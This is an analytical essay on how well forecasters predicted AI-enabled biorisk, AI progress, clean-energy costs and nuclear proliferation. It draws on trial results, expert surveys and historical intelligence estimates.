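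The virologists are the clearest case. They expected AI to multiply novices' success rate by only 1.3, while the superforecasters expected it to double, but the virologists were less accurate because they thought almost a third of novices would succeed without AI. People who have done laboratory work for years may forget how hard it was to learn, like the former weapons scientists whom Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed. The forecasters made the opposite mistake to the observers in the planning-fallacy experiments, who overestimated how long other people's work would take.

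Small numbers weaken this explanation. With 5 completions among 76 people, the true success rate without AI could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%, so the overall median of 12% may have been right. The trial's interval for the multiplier runs up to 2.62, so 2.25 may also have been right. They can't both be right, because the true rate with AI was very probably below 13%. The trial therefore shows that the forecasters expected too many successes with AI, but not how much each cause contributed to the error. The virologists' 30% was clearly too high. Parry and colleagues also caution that the differences between the three groups are noisy, although the order stayed the same in more than 75% of their random resamples of the data.

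The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's result, and the median fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it.

Such a small change may be reasonable despite the large surprise, because laboratory accidents and trained attackers also contribute to the risk, and the trial has no bearing on either. If novices with AI had accounted for a third of the original 0.3%, removing them would leave 0.2%. Forecasters also disagreed with each other by far more than the estimate changed. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, which narrowed considerably after people saw the result and each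 other's predictions.

The forecasters did think a different result would matter. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.7% if a repeat of the trial with newer models found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, and 1.3% if half of the novices with AI succeeded.

The forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the predictions for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%. These predictions look like an overcorrection, because the forecasters had earlier expected 27% and moved almost all the way to the result of a trial with nine completions. Nearly half of the AI group's cloning attempts had failed because of a wrong combination of materials, a mistake that newer models make less often, so the forecasters may now be relying too much on a barrier they had neglected.

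### The 2025 biorisk survey

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran a few months before the trial, with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. That estimate rose to 1.5% when experts imagined that AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of troubleshooting. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025.

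The two estimates put a limit on how likely a consistent forecaster could have thought this capability was. An overall risk is a weighted average:

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

where q is the chance that AI has the capability by early 2026, the date the question specified, and r is the risk if it doesn't. Since r can't be negative, q can't exceed 0.3/1.5, or 20%. Medians from a group needn't fit together exactly, but these ones agree with what the participants said about dates. They were treating as unlikely something that had already happened.

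Taken literally, the experts' answers meant that the risk was now 1.5%. But when the institute surveyed the 77 trial forecasters later that year, their median was 0.3% again. They were a different sample answering a slightly different question, and some may not have known about the test result. The experts in the earlier survey may also have given a written test too much weight.

The experts' other answers support this. They also estimated the risk if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make living influenza virus, which would remove most of the skill barrier. Their median was 1.25%, slightly lower than the 1.5% they gave for AI reaching a test score. The difference could easily be noise, but someone who took the practical barriers seriously would expect a much higher risk once those barriers were gone.

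The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the experts expected two policies to remove about 90% of the risk added by the influenza capability, lowering the total from 1.25% to 0.4%. Under the first, AI companies would keep their most advanced models closed and protect them against attempts to get round their refusals. Under the second, the law would require firms that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Nobody has tested the forecast, and the experts may have relied too heavily on safeguards, since both DNA screening and models' refusals have proved weak in practice. These failures don't contradict the forecast, which assumes a legal requirement that people obey, but they show how far conditions were from the ones the experts imagined.

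Even people who study forecasts can easily confuse capability with practical help. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study, apparently this survey, as showing that superforecasters and biologists were "drastically underestimating uplift". They had actually underestimated a score on a written test. When the institute asked people about uplift itself, they overestimated it.

Epoch AI discusses another miss by the 421 forecasters, who gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high in 2025. OpenAI did raise it, but first applied the high rating to biology as a precaution. The forecasters may therefore have been right about how much AI could help novices and wrong about how OpenAI would handle the uncertainty.

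### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development, is the best-known forecast to have predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped create the scenario, estimated in February that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of predicted progress took about 18 months. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%, or 16 months.

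The grade depends on how one calculates it. On the same data, averaging over types of prediction gave 58–66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In August the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, put the pace at 70–90%, after dropping some older predictions from the calculation, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. One of the scenario's clear overestimates was from that period. It predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5%. Dropping old predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but it makes the August figure a poor guide to the scenario's overall accuracy.

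Even though progress ran at 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, the scenario was closer on many measures than forecasts of much slower progress. A government that prepares for a dangerous capability in 12 months loses little if it arrives in 18, but a government that expects it in ten years would probably not be ready.

The scenario's largest error concerned how much the public would care. The 421 people surveyed made the same mistake. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Public alarm could help lead to laws against dangerous uses of AI, so people who overestimate it are relying on a restraint that may not exist. However, the AI Futures Project questions whether it chose a good measure, because AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier.

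The 2022 tournament contains a useful check on the idea that forecasters always underestimate technology. Its participants were far too optimistic about clean energy.

| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

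The experts overestimated carbon capture by a factor of 60. Both technologies require expensive plants, which take money and permits as well as good engineering to build. These results could mean that forecasters neglect physical obstacles and overrate obstacles to software. The laboratory trial would fit this pattern, since its tasks also ended with hands-on laboratory work.

But AI's commercial success doesn't fit the simpler claim that people overestimate practical effects. The 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. According to Todd, superforecasters on the panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* was too low. It projected $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic's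 annualised revenue was about $65 billion. However, most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Customers will pay for a tool long before it changes the economy, and a tool can sell well without helping a novice grow cells.

### Nuclear proliferation and terrorism

Older threat forecasts have had longer to succeed or fail. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, reviewed six decades of forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons and found them far more pessimistic than events justified. In March 1963 President Kennedy suggested there could be 15 to 25 new nuclear states by the 1970s. By 1975 there were three: China, which had tested a bomb in 1964, and Israel and India, which had become unofficial nuclear powers (*The End of Nuclear Proliferation?*, The National Interest).

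Moeed Yusuf's main explanation is that early forecasters focused on technology and paid too little attention to intent. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country had yet resisted making a nuclear bomb once it was physically able to. Only four countries had made one by then, so the sample was tiny, and his claim may already have been wrong. Two other British analysts, Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, judged in 1962 that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957 and had chosen not to.

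A month before Kennedy's remark, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had sent him a list of eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons within about a decade. McNamara rated China's motivation high, Israel's moderate to high, West Germany's moderate, and that of the other five low or unclear. Three of the eight, China, Israel and India, had the bomb by 1975. A forecast limited to countries with at least moderate-to-high motivation would have got China and Israel right, missed India, and wrongly included Egypt, which McNamara rated but left off the list. That would still have been a much better forecast than Kennedy's 15 to 25.

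American analysts neglected lack of motive in countries that could build a bomb, but they also relied too much on technical barriers that determined states soon overcame. Five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, the CIA circulated a report that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. In 1962 American intelligence thought that technical difficulties and dwindling Soviet aid might delay a Chinese test by several years beyond 1963. China tested in 1964, with highly enriched uranium that the CIA had not expected to be ready before 1966.

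Forecasters could also overreact to a single event. Beaton had predicted with Maddox that many capable countries would continue to refrain from building nuclear weapons. He changed his mind after China's test, and in 1966 he suggested that eight more states could acquire them between 1975 and 1985, with as many as 32 potential nuclear states by 1995.

A warning may fail to come true because it persuaded people to prevent what it described. CSIS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* credits the slow spread of nuclear weapons to treaties, American promises to defend allies, and penalties for states that try to build a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, after Kennedy's remark, and Yusuf thinks that pessimistic forecasts influenced the policies behind it. This excuse is less convincing for later forecasts, which were made by people who knew about these barriers. Experts surveyed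 by Senator Richard Lugar's office in 2004–2005 predicted as many as seven new nuclear states by 2016. The National Interest counts none, so it must treat North Korea, which first tested a bomb in 2006, as already a nuclear state when the survey was done.

In December 2008, a commission set up by the US Congress forecast that, unless the world acted urgently, terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. It thought a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one. Terrorists didn't carry out a mass-casualty attack of either kind in that period. Somebody posted letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama in 2013, but the commission clearly meant something much worse.

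The WMD Commission's follow-up, *Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism* (2010), gives four reasons for the forecast: terrorists were trying to get such weapons, the weapons suited their tactics, they had global reach and good organisation, and materials and technology were spreading. All four are enabling factors. The report describes biological weapons as "well within their present capabilities", but its next sentence states that al Qaeda would acquire the capability if it recruited skilled scientists. It also treats the possibility that an attack fails in execution as good fortune that nobody should count on. That is sound advice for planning a defence, but a probability estimate has to account for attacks that fail.

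This is the clearest example of neglect in any of the forecasts here, although the failed prediction itself is weak evidence. Suppose a sceptic in 2008 had put the chance of an attack within five years at 10%. Five years without an attack had a 90% chance if the sceptic was right and just under 50% if the commission was, so the outcome favours the sceptic by less than two to one. The longer record is more informative, since there was still no such attack by the end of 2023, and at the commission's implied rate the chance of 15 years without one was about 12.5%.

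People objected at the time, too. ASIS's *Nuclear Threat* (2009) reports that several experts at a counterterrorism conference doubted that the risk was so high. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) calls well-known exercises about smallpox and plague attacks "very highly exaggerated to hysterical" and cites books from 2004 and 2005 that had already made the argument. Downes and Hobbs note in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (2017) that estimates for nuclear terrorism vary wildly and that there is no historical record to test them against.

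### How far the pattern can be trusted

The hundreds of forecasts contain only a handful of independent tests. One wave of progress in language models decided most of the AI capability questions. The evidence on practical help in biology comes mainly from one trial with nine completions. Nuclear forecasts aren't independent either, because American experts and policymakers had long shared one view of how weapons spread, which Pelopidas (2011) calls the "proliferation paradigm" in *Oracles of Proliferation*. If a shared assumption is mistaken, many bad forecasts based on it are little more evidence than one.

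Scoring forecasts early also exaggerates how much they underestimated the speed of AI progress. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster names 2030 as the median date for each of 20 milestones. By 2026 perhaps four have happened, all years early, and none can be late yet, so anyone who checks then will see only underestimates. This affects the virology test, the Millennium Prize problem and the panel's forecasts for 2030. It also affects the Olympiad question in the 2022 tournament, because that question would have stayed open if no AI had won gold. Without the Olympiad question, the average probability that superforecasters gave the AI outcomes rises from 9.7% to 12.2%, and the experts' average rises from 24.6% to 30%, so most of the underestimate remains.

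The survey of 421 people avoids the problem because every question had the same deadline. Its benchmark forecasts were the most accurate of all, perhaps because its participants expected fast progress or because they had to forecast only a year ahead.

Several of the graders assessed their own work. Todd chose which of his forecasts to discuss, and the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and helped write up the 421-person survey. None of them obviously graded themselves too generously. Todd's article is largely about his mistakes, and the AI Futures Project gave the most weight to the method that produced the lower grade. Still, no independent grader has scored a fixed list of AI forecasts on both capability and practical effect.

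In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so participants' track records could not settle their disputes about catastrophe. A real connection could have gone undetected, though, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. If only 30% of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between people, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as 0.25 × √0.3, or about 0.14. With 169 participants, chance alone could produce a correlation of that size.

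Measured accuracy also depends on which questions happen to resolve. Individual participants in the tournament failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that then didn't happen. Superforecasters gave lower figures than experts both for AI progress, which they underestimated, and for the laboratory trial, where they came closest to the result. They may have understood the trial better, but a general habit of expecting less to happen would produce the same record. That habit would also look like good judgment about a rare catastrophe until one happened.
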